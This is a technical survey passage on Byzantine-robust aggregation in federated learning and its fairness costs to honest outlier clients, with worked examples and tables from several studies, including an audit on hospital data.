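$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2$$

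Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average honest loss, and $B$ sets how fast disagreement grows. They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can give any guarantee unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and that below this limit the remaining error is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the average loss. An honest majority is enough only when $B=0$. With 20% attackers, the middle factor is 0.33 for $B^2=0$, 0.5 for $B^2=1$ and 1 for $B^2=2$, and at $B^2=3$ the error has no upper limit.

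The proof again uses two cases that the server can't tell apart. There are ten clients, and up to two may be malicious. Two clients pull the parameter towards $z$, two pull it towards 0 with equal strength, and the other six pull it weakly towards 0. Either the first pair or the second could be malicious.

If the second pair is malicious, the honest optimum depends on how strongly the other six clients' losses curve. It is $0.25z$ if they curve as strongly as the pairs' losses, and $0.97z$ if their curvature is only a hundredth of that. If the first pair is malicious, the optimum is 0. Whether the server includes a small group with strongly curved losses therefore matters more when many other clients have nearly flat losses.

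Allouah and colleagues tested several robust rules on MNIST with ten honest clients that each held a single class. All the rules stopped converging once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This result fits the theorem, but it does not prove that every rule would fail at the same point.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that sampling clients raises the risk further, because it produces the attacker-heavy rounds described earlier. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten clients in each of 1,000 rounds. A sample contains one attacker on average, but there is about an even chance that at least one sample contains five or more.

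A server that uses a trimmed mean to guard against four attackers per round removes the four highest and four lowest values for each parameter and keeps the other two. A typical round has only one attacker, so at least seven of the eight discarded values come from honest clients. The server discards honest values in every round, although it rarely needs to trim this much.

### Averaging clients in random buckets

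Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which reduces the differences between honest clients' updates before the server applies a robust rule. The server randomly divides the clients into buckets of $s$ clients, averages the updates in each bucket, and applies the rule only to the averages. This divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by $s$, but one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket.

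The table shows the reported accuracy on MNIST with heterogeneous data. The tests without an attack used 20 honest clients and made each digit class rarer than the one before. The tests with the mimic attack used 25 clients, five of them malicious, and balanced classes.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of 2 | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, buckets of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
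| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Without bucketing, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned little beyond the most common digits, even though every client was honest. Under the mimic attack, the plain average did best. The attackers' copies of one honest client's updates raised that client's share of the average from 5% to 24%, but the average still included all the other clients. Most of the harm came from how the robust rules responded to the copies.

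The gain from larger buckets is limited. With 25 clients and five attackers, buckets of two produce 13 averages, and the attackers may control five of them. Buckets of three produce only nine, so the attackers may control a majority. Allouah and colleagues also point out in *Fixing by Mixing* that no bucket size is guaranteed to reduce heterogeneity in every round. If two clients send +1 and two send −1, and the draw pairs clients with the same update, the averages differ as much as the original updates did.

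### Clients with rare images

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper on the tension between fairness and robustness. It considered performance fairness and measured robustness by average performance on honest devices after an attack. Li and colleagues noted that fair training can amplify poisoning, while robust methods can filter out rare but informative updates. They identified heterogeneous data as a root cause of the conflict and proposed giving each device its own model. Averaged over datasets and attacks, they reported test accuracy about six percentage points higher than the strongest robust alternative.

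Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tracked which clients the defences selected. They used 200 clients with CIFAR-10 images, and ten clients trained in each round. The attacker had pictures of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck", and ten honest clients had the same kind of pictures with correct labels. Krum never selected any of these honest clients. Multi-Krum selected them occasionally, but only when several of them took part in the same round. When the server samples ten of 200 clients at random, an honest client with these pictures trains alongside another such client in only about a third of its rounds.

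The honest clients that Krum excluded also had data that could have weakened the backdoor. In other tests, the backdoor became less effective as Wang and colleagues gave honest clients more of the rare images with correct labels.

A further test gave 90 clients similar CIFAR-10 data and gave one honest client an extra 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. Krum kept the backdoor out but also rejected this client, so the model performed poorly on the WOW planes. Without a defence, accuracy was more even across clients, but the backdoor succeeded. The test measured evenness as the lowest client accuracy divided by the highest. This probably made the undefended model look better than it was, because only the attacker had Southwest images, so no honest client's score included the backdoor's damage. Krum is also an extreme defence to test because it discards all but one client.

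### A hospital audit

These tests used artificially divided image sets. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a single-author preprint, used medical data that were naturally divided between institutions.

| Dataset | Participants | Largest share of training data | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 41% | Switzerland, 6% |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast US, 29% | Canada, 5% |
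| Skin images | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53% | Centre 5, 2% |

The audit covers eight rules: the plain average, median, trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, geometric median and centred clipping. Malkani tested them with and without weighting by the number of training examples, in 54,214 training runs. The runs covered every hospital as the sole attacker and every pair of hospitals attacking together. The attacks included flipped labels, reversed updates, random noise and malicious updates kept within the spread of honest ones.

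Krum and Multi-Krum need at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven, so none of these rules works with only four hospitals. With four hospitals and one assumed attacker, the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values and averages the other two, which makes it identical to the median.

The heart disease results are accuracies, and the skin results are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each type of lesion. The breast cancer results are the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks in the correct order of survival. All are on a scale of 0 to 100 points.

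### Separating lost data from attack damage

When a large hospital attacks, the model suffers twice, because it receives poisoned updates and also loses that hospital's honest ones. For each attack, Malkani ran a matching control without the attacking hospital and split the change in performance $M$ into two parts:

$$M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{clean}} = \underbrace{(M_{\text{control}}-M_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{lost honest data}} + \underbrace{(M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{control}})}_{\text{attack damage}}$$

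All three runs use the same random batches for the remaining hospitals, except under the random-noise attack. The comparison covers the same honest hospitals in all three. The next table shows both parts, in points, when the largest participant attacks and the server uses an unweighted rule.

| Rule | Skin: lost data | Skin: attack damage | Breast cancer: lost data | Breast cancer: attack damage |
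|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10.6 | −8.5 | −3.8 | −18.8 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 | −4.4 | −3.6 |
| Trimmed mean | −9.1 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −4.7 |
| Geometric median | −7.7 | −3.3 | −6.2 | −6.9 |
| Centred clipping | −10.4 | −2.9 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| Krum | −7.2 | +5.7 | −4.5 | −0.8 |
| Multi-Krum | −13.5 | +2.0 | −3.6 | −5.2 |

On skin images, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping lost 7.5 to 10.4 points from missing data and 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack. Without the control, these defences would have appeared to fail badly, but even a defence that identified the attacker perfectly could not have recovered the missing data. On heart disease, when Cleveland or Hungary attacked, the median, geometric median and centred clipping lost 15.0 to 19.1 points from missing data and at most 2.6 from the attack.

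In the breast cancer results, by contrast, the attack did more harm than the missing data under most rules. Northeast holds less than a third of the data, so its absence matters less. The finding that missing data causes most of the harm therefore seems to depend on one participant holding a dominant share of the data.

The table excludes Baruch and colleagues' attack. In the audit's version of it, the attacker builds its update from an average that includes its own honest update, which restores some of the information that is supposed to be missing. Malkani found that this could distort the measured attack damage by up to 24.9 points.

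The control runs also show that if the server permanently excluded centre 0 by mistake, the other centres would lose the amounts in the first column. The excluded hospital would lose too, because it would get a model trained without its data. When Malkani tested the control models on the absent hospital's own patients, the largest losses were 34.4 points on heart disease, for Hungary, and 42.0 points on skin images.

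### Who loses influence when everyone is honest

The server can't tell whether anyone is attacking, so it runs its defence in clean rounds too. The audit measured each participant's influence ratio in clean runs with the defence set to allow for one attacker. This table shows the participant with the lowest ratio under each unweighted rule.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
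| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Centre 0, 0.63 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |
| Krum | Not valid | South, 0.00 | Centre 0, 0.00 |
| Multi-Krum | Not valid | West, 0.58 | Centre 3, 0.00 |

The smallest hospital lost the most only on heart disease. On skin images, most rules discounted the centre with more than half of the data, and on breast cancer the South was the third-largest region and the West the second-largest. Under the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, how much a participant was discounted depended on how far its updates were from the consensus. That distance depends on the data and on the length of the update, and the larger institutions sent the more distant updates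 on skin images and breast cancer.

When one participant loses influence, others gain it. On skin images, the geometric median gave centre 5, the smallest, 1.67 times its nominal share of influence and raised accuracy there from 76.6% to 91.3%. But balanced accuracy over all centres fell from 49.6 to 44.2 points, because the rule discarded much of what centre 0's 9,930 training images could have contributed.

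Discounting does not always lower average accuracy. On heart disease, the median raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, even though it halved Switzerland's influence. Centred clipping stayed within 0.2 points of the plain average's accuracy on skin images and breast cancer, and exceeded it by 2.5 points on heart disease.

The audit tested only linear and logistic models, which for skin images used features from a fixed, pretrained network. The breast cancer test sets contain only 32 deaths in total, and Switzerland's test set has only 16 patients. None of the eight rules forecasts updates or estimates their later effects, so the results do not show which participants lookahead defences of those kinds would discount.

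### When sample sizes decide the result

Weighting by sample size seems fairer to large hospitals and improves the plain average on all three datasets, but it can give one hospital complete control of a weighted median. A weighted median sorts the values for each parameter and takes the one at which the cumulative weight reaches half the total. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight, so the other five centres together can never reach half, and the median is always centre 0's value.

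The weighted geometric median gives the same result for a related reason. Each centre pulls the solution towards its own update with a force equal to its weight. The other centres' combined pull is at most 0.466, which is too weak to move the solution away from centre 0's update.

In the clean runs, centre 0 therefore had an influence ratio of 1/0.534 = 1.87, and the other centres had ratios of 0.00 to 0.01. Accuracy at centre 1 was 74.3% with the weighted average but 43.1% with the weighted medians. When centre 0 attacked, the weighted median copied its poisoned updates. The attack caused 25.1 points of damage, compared with 3.8 without weights, and balanced accuracy fell almost to chance.

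A hospital can also lose all influence when no hospital has a majority of the weight. Under the weighted median, Switzerland's influence ratio on heart disease was 0.00. The weights are 40.9% for Cleveland, 35.4% for Hungary, 17.5% for a US veterans' hospital (VA) and 6.2% for Switzerland. Any two of the first three together have more than half of the weight, and none of them reaches half alone, even with Switzerland's share added. Switzerland's value can therefore never be the median for any parameter, and the result is the same as if Switzerland had not joined.

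### Does exclusion protect the worst-served client?

One argument for these rules is that attacks also harm honest clients, so the worst-served client may still be better off with a strict defence. The table uses the audit's skin-image results to compare this directly. It gives balanced accuracy at the worst-served honest centre, without weights and with one assumed attacker. The attacked column averages over attackers and types of attack.

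| Rule | No attack | One attacker | Share of runs with an attack needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 45.5 | 38.5 | – |
| Centred clipping | 45.3 | 45.1 | 3% |
| Trimmed mean | 41.5 | 42.7 | 49% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.1 | 41.2 | 73% |
| Median | 39.0 | 39.2 | 90% |
| Geometric median | 39.5 | 37.8 | Never |
| Krum | 18.2 | 17.9 | Never |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With the trimmed mean, for example, the worst-served centre is 4.0 points worse off without an attack and 4.2 points better off with one, so it benefits on balance only if at least 49% of training runs contain an attacker. For centred clipping, 3% is enough. The reply therefore holds for some defences but not for others. The geometric median left the worst-served centre slightly worse off even under attack.

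With two attackers, defence is more worthwhile. The worst-served centre gets 37.5 points with the plain average, 40.1 with the median, 39.3 with the geometric median and 44.5 with centred clipping. But the median still breaks even only if attacks occur in about 71% of runs.

These averages give mild and severe attacks equal weight, whereas a hospital may care mainly about the most severe. They can also hide harm that the defence makes possible. On heart disease data, Malkani tested an attack that stays one standard deviation from the honest mean in every parameter. The attack hardly changed accuracy at the worst-served hospital under the plain average, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median.

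The reply is stronger when the attacker deliberately targets a group. Rance and Svoboda designed an attack that raises accuracy on some data and lowers it on the rest. The attacker trains a model $x$ with the desired bias and predicts the honest clients' average model $w$ by training on ordinary data. It then sends

$$c_0 = \frac{n_0-n}{n_0}\,w + \frac{n}{n_0}\,x$$

where $n_0$ is its own number of examples and $n$ is the total. If the prediction is good, the weighted average is close to $x$.

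In a test with census records, the attack targeted people recorded as female and increased the gap in accuracy by 53.4 percentage points. With the trimmed mean the increase was only 1.8 points, and with Krum the gap shrank slightly, but with weak random noise the increase was still 51.7 points. The trimmed mean and Krum also widened the gap between common and uncommon data, by a median of 1.95 and 0.53 points respectively. That harm is small compared with the attack's 53 points, but all clients had similar data in this test, so honest outliers were mild. Rance and Svoboda accept that the harm can be negligible on some tasks, but argue that an operator can't easily predict which.

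Other evidence on demographic groups is less detailed. According to Malkani, Touat and Bouchenak observed demographic unfairness when servers use robust rules on tabular data, in a 2023 workshop paper, *Towards robust and bias-free federated learning*. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) also note in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* that one client may hold data from several groups. A server can therefore harm a group without excluding any client completely, and the influence ratios in the audit would not show it.

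### A one-step test can exclude a useful client

Rance and Svoboda also tried judging each update by its immediate effect on fairness, a one-step form of lookahead. On CIFAR-10 this limited the attack's effect on the accuracy gap to 0.34 percentage points, compared with 85 without a defence.

The same test rejected an honest client's update in another toy task. Six clients learned the exclusive OR of two inputs, which is 1 only if the inputs differ. Five had no examples of (0, 1), and the sixth had all four combinations. Including the sixth client's update made the model temporarily worse on the others' data, so the test rejected it. The final model got (0, 1) wrong, and accuracy on the sixth client's data was 75% instead of 100%.

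A longer horizon could in principle protect this client, because its updates do harm only at first and the server measured their effect too early. The rejected client had the same four combinations that a representative test set would contain, so unusual data alone do not explain the failure.

### Occasional and repeated exclusion

In one case in the audit, the false exclusion rate does not show that the same client is excluded repeatedly. Multi-Krum with six participants and one assumed attacker keeps five updates per round, so in clean runs it always excludes one honest participant in six. If the exclusions rotated evenly, each participant would have a fifth of the weight in five rounds out of six, for an average share of one sixth and an influence ratio of 1.

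On skin images, Multi-Krum instead excluded the same centre, centre 3, throughout training, giving it a ratio of 0.00. The false exclusion rate is 17% in both cases. When centre 0 attacked, Multi-Krum rejected the poisoned update and had to admit centre 3. Malkani gives this as the reason the model did two points better with a poisoned centre 0 than without it.

Occasionally excluding a client has much the same effect as slightly reducing its weight. In the earlier example, the best parameter value is 0 for nine clients' data and 1 for the tenth client's, and ordinary training settles at 0.10. If the server excludes the tenth client in a random 5% of rounds and training uses small steps, the parameter still averages about 0.095. If the server excludes it in every round, the parameter settles at 0 and the client's data has no influence on the model.

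A server can repeatedly exclude the same honest clients even when clients' data are similar. Rance and Svoboda recorded how Krum ranked ten clients over 40 rounds of CIFAR-10 training, with data distributed at random. The attacker consistently ranked last, but some honest clients also consistently ranked below others. A server that excluded a fixed number of clients each round would tend to exclude the same ones.

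Training may also make the problem worse. The permanent error can disappear when one model fits every honest client's data. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that honest gradients then shrink together, so attackers stand out, but their proof requires the clients to disagree only mildly. If the server excludes an honest outlier early, the model fits only the other clients' data. Their gradients shrink while the outlier's may not, so the outlier can look more suspicious as training continues.

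## Reducing weight instead of excluding, and other ways to keep honest outliers

A server can give a suspicious client less weight instead of excluding it, so an honest client that is wrongly suspected keeps some influence on the model. But an honest outlier and an attacker that sends the same update still get the same weight, so several defences also use a small set of trusted examples to tell them apart.

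### How Romoa sets its weights

After each local step, Romoa's server sorts the clients' similarity scores into clusters and subtracts a cluster centre from each score. It does this for all three kinds of score and keeps the lowest of the three differences, so one poor score is enough to reduce a client's weight. If $s_i$ is the result for client $i$, the new weight is

$$F_i \leftarrow \frac12\cdot\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}} + \frac12\,F_i^{\text{old}}$$

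Half of each client's weight comes from a softmax of the scores, and the other half comes from the previous step. Every client starts with a weight of $1/n$, because Mao and colleagues assume that all clients are initially honest.

Romoa computes these weights separately for each parameter, but a version with one weight per client shows how they behave. Suppose there are ten clients and nine of them always score 0. The tenth also scores 0, except in steps when the server flags it. It then scores −1, and its softmax share is $e^{-1}/(9+e^{-1}) = 0.039$.

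| Step | Flagged once, at step 1 | Flagged at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.043 |
| Much later | 0.100 | 0.039 |

A single false alarm reduces the client's weight by 30%, but the client regains most of that within two steps. Romoa aggregates only at every fourth step, so an alarm at step 1 lowers the client's weight in the aggregate by 4%, while an alarm at step 4 lowers it by the full 30%.

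The memory spreads the weight the client loses after an alarm over time but does not reduce the total. Without memory, the client would lose 0.061 of weight for one step, while with memory it loses 0.030, then 0.015, then 0.008 and so on, which also adds up to 0.061. If false alarms come at random in 5% of steps, the client's average weight is 0.097 with or without memory.

A client that the server flags at every step ends up with an influence ratio of 0.39, whether it is an attacker or an honest outlier. In the earlier example, where the best parameter value is 0 for nine clients and 1 for the tenth, the model would settle at 0.04. The tenth client's loss would be 0.92, compared with 0.81 at full weight and 1.00 if the server excluded it. Down-weighting therefore avoids less than half of the increase in loss that exclusion would cause this client.

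A persistent attacker also keeps some influence and can offset its lower weight by sending a larger update. At a weight of 0.039, an update about 2.5 times as long has the same effect as the original at full weight. Of Romoa's scores, only the Pearson-type one could penalise the extra length. An attacker that behaves honestly for three steps and poisons only the fourth has a weight of 0.070 when the server aggregates, compared with 0.043 after four flagged steps.

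### Two problems with the printed formulas

The Pearson-type score has no lower limit. It divides the cosine by the standard deviations of two displacements, which are likely to be small because the 2021 experiments used a learning rate of 0.001. If both standard deviations are 0.01, the score is 10,000 times the cosine, so two clients whose cosines differ by 0.001 have scores that differ by 10. A client that scores −10 has a softmax share of about five millionths.

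The memory still protects such a client for a while, because the client's weight can fall by at most half at each step. The weight is 0.05 after one alarm, 0.006 after four in a row and 0.0004 after eight. Romoa can therefore come close to excluding a client within two rounds, although Mao and colleagues designed it to avoid wasting anyone's work.

The other problem is the choice of cluster centre. As printed, the formula subtracts the centre of the cluster containing the client's score. If one client's score is so low that it forms its own cluster, the difference is zero and the client keeps its full weight. Mao and colleagues report that the attacker's weights in their tests were very different from those of honest clients, which the history did not affect. Their program therefore probably uses a common centre and limits the Pearson-type score in some way.

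### What the 2024 version measures

The 2021 experiments did not measure fairness, so they give no evidence that Romoa's weights are fairer to honest clients than exclusion is. In their 2024 experiments, Mao and colleagues measured only performance fairness, using the standard deviation of test accuracy across honest clients.

Mao and colleagues compared Romoa-AFL with only two methods: Ditto, which gives each client its own model, and RFFL, which uses a reputation system. Romoa-AFL had the smaller spread in most cases, but a larger one with ten clients and one attacker, where each client held a single class. They attribute this exception mainly to Ditto and RFFL being less accurate everywhere, with average accuracy about 20% below that of Romoa-AFL.

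Mao and colleagues left Krum, the median and the other robust rules out of the comparison because they considered it unfair to judge methods not designed for fairness. But their main criticism of these rules is that discarding clients' work is unfair. Testing that claim would require measuring the spread in accuracy, and preferably the influence ratios, under Krum and both versions of Romoa.

The 2024 experiments also raised the weight on the current score from a half to 0.9. In the ten-client example, one alarm would cut the client's weight to 0.045, and it would be back at 0.095 one step later. Past scores count for so little here that an attacker gains little from earlier good behaviour. This makes accumulated trust, the explanation Mao and colleagues suggest, a less likely reason for the success of the adaptive attack on Romoa-AFL. The attack worked much better when the attackers could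 imitate honest updates, which would also give them good current scores.

### Discounting clients that are too similar

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, proposed FoolsGold, a defence against Sybils, which are fake clients controlled by one attacker. FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspicious. Sybils share a goal, so their updates tend to point the same way round after round, whereas honest clients whose data differ send updates that point in different directions.

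The FoolsGold server adds up each client's past updates and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums. A client's initial weight is one minus its highest similarity to any other client. Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95, two hospitals with similar patients have a similarity of 0.90, and a hospital with unusual patients has a highest similarity of 0.30. Each Sybil then starts with a weight of 0.05, each of the two similar hospitals with 0.10, and the unusual hospital with 0.70. FoolsGold then rescales the weights, which widens these gaps.

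The honest outlier does best under this rule, and the two ordinary hospitals lose almost as much weight as the Sybils, so participation fairness improves for unusual clients but gets worse for typical ones. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the rule reduces the weight of most honest clients, while a single attacker with a unique update keeps its full weight.

An attacker with several clients can also make their updates look different. Suppose the attacker wants to push the model by $p$ using two Sybils. One sends $p+v$ and the other $p-v$, where $v$ has the same length as $p$ and is at a right angle to it. The two updates have a cosine similarity of zero, so the basic rule does not discount them, but they still add up to $2p$. FoolsGold needs no trusted data, but the server must see the same clients repeatedly to build their histories.

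### Comparing clients with a trusted update

FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021) compares each client with an update $g_0$ that the server computes from its own clean data. The weight of client $i$ is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)\big)$$

The server also scales every update to the length of $g_0$, so attackers can't gain influence by sending longer ones. An update that points 90 degrees or more away from the server's gets no weight, so FLTrust excludes some clients and reduces the weight of others.

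FLTrust works well against reversed updates. In tests reported in *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it reached 81.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks that reversed the honest average, the same as without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 44% under an attack that keeps malicious updates about as far from honest ones as honest ones are from each other.

An attacker can still push the model sideways, at a right angle to $g_0$. An update that points exactly sideways gets zero weight, and one that points along $g_0$ doesn't push the model sideways, so the attacker needs an angle in between. At an angle $\varphi$ to $g_0$, the update's weight is $\cos\varphi$ and its sideways part is $\sin\varphi$ times the length of $g_0$. The product is largest at 45°, where the sideways push is half that of an update of the same length pointing exactly sideways at full weight.

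The same rule applies to an honest outlier, so its weight depends on what the server's dataset contains. Suppose common cases produce the update (1, 0) and rare cases produce (0, 1).

| Share of rare cases in the server's data | Weight, client with common cases | Weight, client with rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Even if the server's dataset reflected the population accurately, the rare client would still get only about a ninth of the others' weight. FLTrust improves participation fairness only for clients that resemble the trusted data, and whoever assembles that data decides which clients those are. Mao and colleagues note that FLTrust also tends to be less robust when its trusted images come from a different source, such as ImageNet.

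### Learning the weights

A server can also learn how much weight to give each client during training instead of using a fixed formula. In FedAA (He, Chen and Zhang, 2025), a reinforcement learning agent sets the weights using the distances between the clients' models. Sun and colleagues object that these weights still depend on how far a client's model is from the others, so an honest outlier remains at a disadvantage.

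In FUSE's tests, FedAA had the highest accuracy on MNIST without an attack, 96.4%, but this fell to 43% under the most damaging attack. Its worst-case accuracy on the other three tasks was between 22% and 31%, although some of these averages leave out runs that collapsed completely. FedAA shares two authors with FUSE, so careless reproduction probably does not explain the poor results. They suggest that learning the weights does not make up for missing information. An adaptive attacker can keep its updates close to the honest ones and receive whatever weight the agent gives to such updates.

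### Comparing clients within groups, and testing for group bias

Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning on Non-i.i.d. Data*, sought to protect minorities that legitimately differ from most clients. The server compares each client with similar clients instead of with all clients. In the earlier ten-client example, the two clients that average −0.20 would form their own group, and the server would keep both because each is normal for that group.

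This improves participation fairness for honest outliers whose data resembles that of some other clients. It also improves performance fairness, because the model can then learn from their data. A client with unique data still has no similar clients to be compared with. The method needs an honest majority in every group, which is harder to ensure than a majority overall. If two attackers join a group with one honest client, that client becomes the outlier, even if attackers make up only 20% of all clients.

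How the server forms the groups therefore matters. If it groups clients by their updates, attackers can create their own group, and if it relies on clients' own descriptions, attackers can lie. An auditor who checked each hospital's patient population would prevent both, but would have the same power over outliers as someone who selects trusted data.

FedVal (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses validation data held by the server to score each client's update for accuracy and for bias between groups. The scores determine the update's weight in the aggregate. An honest client whose data help the model with a neglected group can therefore gain weight even if its update looks unusual. FedVal is the only method in this comparison that targets group fairness directly.

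The operator chooses the validation data and the groups to check. A group gets no protection if it has no examples in the validation set, or if it is checked only as part of a larger group. An attacker can exploit the same gaps, for example with a backdoor that affects only inputs missing from the server's data. The attacker could also raise its own weight by using the same update to improve the model for a neglected group.

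### Separating a large honest update from an exaggerated one

Fair training makes honest outliers harder to protect. Under the q-fair objective, clients on which the model does badly get more influence. One way to implement this is for each client to multiply its own update by its loss:

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the client's loss, $\Delta_i$ is its ordinary update and $q$ is the strength of the fairness effect. The server receives only the product $u_i$, so it can't tell whether an unusually long update comes from a client with a high loss or from one that multiplied its update to gain influence.

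H-nobs (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removes the longest updates, which are often the ones that fair training is designed to enlarge. FUSE (Sun and colleagues) instead checks whether an update could have come from an honest mixture of classes. The server holds 20 trusted examples of each class and uses them to compute the update $g_c$ that each class $c$ would produce alone.

This check assumes that clients differ only in how much of each class they have. Pictures of cats, for example, must follow the same distribution at every client. A client with 30% cats and 70% dogs then sends 0.3 times the cat update plus 0.7 times the dog update, all multiplied by $F_i^q$. The multipliers on the class updates can have any total, but none can be negative, so the possible combinations form a cone, a region that extends outwards from zero.

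For each update, the server finds the closest point in the cone by choosing non-negative multipliers $a_c$ that minimise

$$\Big\|u_i - \sum_c a_c\, g_c\Big\|^2$$

It then calculates a mass $L_i$ and a residual $D_i$ for each client. The mass is the sum of the multipliers, which should be close to $F_i^q$ for an honest client. The residual is the squared distance from the update to the cone, divided by the squared length of the update, and is close to 0 for an honest client. The server rejects clients whose mass is more than 2.5 times the median. It then rejects the remaining clients with the largest residuals until it has removed $f$ clients in total, where $f$ is the expected number of attackers.

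Suppose two classes have the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $q=1$. The model's loss is 0.4 on the first class and 1.6 on the second. Most clients have equal amounts of both classes, so their loss and the median mass are both 1.0. The server expects two attackers.

| Client | Update sent | Mass | Residual | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest client | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 | Keep |
| Honest outlier, second class only | (0, 1.6) | 1.6 | 0 | Keep |
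| Attacker: outlier's update times five | (0, 8) | 8.0 | 0 | Reject for mass |
| Attacker: typical update reversed | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | Reject for residual |

A rule that removed the two longest updates would reject the honest outlier and the exaggerated copy but keep the reversed update. FUSE keeps the outlier because its direction matches a known class and its mass is plausible.

The test accepts some updates that honest training can't produce. For instance, an attacker could send (1.6, 0), which has a mass of 1.6 and lies inside the cone. But an honest client with only the first class would have a loss of 0.4, so its mass should also be 0.4. FUSE estimates each client's loss from its mixture of classes, but uses the estimate only to adjust the step size. Comparing the estimated loss with the mass would catch this attacker, although errors in estimating the loss and the mass would also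 cause some false alarms.

### How well FUSE protects accuracy and honest clients

Sun and colleagues tested FUSE on three image tasks and on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic. EMNIST-Balanced contains handwritten characters in 47 classes. In each round, ten of 100 honest clients took part, and the attacker added four fake ones. The table gives the accuracy under whichever of the seven attacks was most damaging.

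| Task | FUSE, worst attack | Best rival, worst attack | FUSE, no attack | Best rival, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 43.8% | 82.3% | 81.9% |
| MNIST | 92.4% | 88.5% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 78.3% | 61.2% | 79.1% | 80.3% |
| AGNews | 77.8% | 64.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% |

FUSE gained 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points in the worst case. Without an attack, it scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 to 2.6 points lower on the other tasks. Performance was also fairer under attack. Among the worst-served 10% of clients on CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy was 64% with FUSE and 31% with FLTrust.

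The comparison favours FUSE somewhat, because every method that needed the number of attackers was given the correct number, and because fair training changes the size of updates in ways that most rival methods were not designed to handle. FLTrust is the more informative comparison, since it also has clean data on the server. It was the best rival on all three image tasks.

Sun and colleagues also recorded which clients the server rejected. Each cell below gives the share of high-loss honest updates rejected, then the share of malicious updates rejected. High-loss updates come from the 20% of honest clients with the highest loss in the round. BOBA (Bao, Wu and He, 2024) is an earlier method that also models updates as mixtures of classes but requires the multipliers to add up to one.

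| Task | H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% / 63% | 0.3% / 27% | 0.2% / 99% |
| MNIST | 36% / 61% | 5.6% / 37% | 1.7% / 96% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 24% / 66% | 0% / 14% | 0% / 99.8% |
| AGNews | 22% / 69% | 0% / 30% | 9.7% / 86% |

Removing four of the 14 updates at random would reject 29% of each group. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, H-nobs rejected high-loss honest clients at a higher rate than that. BOBA kept these clients' updates but also kept most of the attackers' updates.

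The 9.7% on AGNews is an average over seven attacks, and one attack accounts for all of it. Under the attack of Baruch and colleagues, FUSE rejected 68% of high-loss honest updates and none of the malicious ones. The server always removed four clients, so in these rounds it removed four of the ten honest ones and kept all four attackers. The attack lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, so a server that monitored accuracy alone might not have detected it.

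The counts cover the first 300 rounds, when honest clients' losses are still close together. Over all of training, high-loss clients on CIFAR-10 kept 95% of the influence that fair training gives them, compared with 99.8% in the early rounds. On MNIST, they kept 94%, compared with 98% in the early rounds.

### The effect of the cone test

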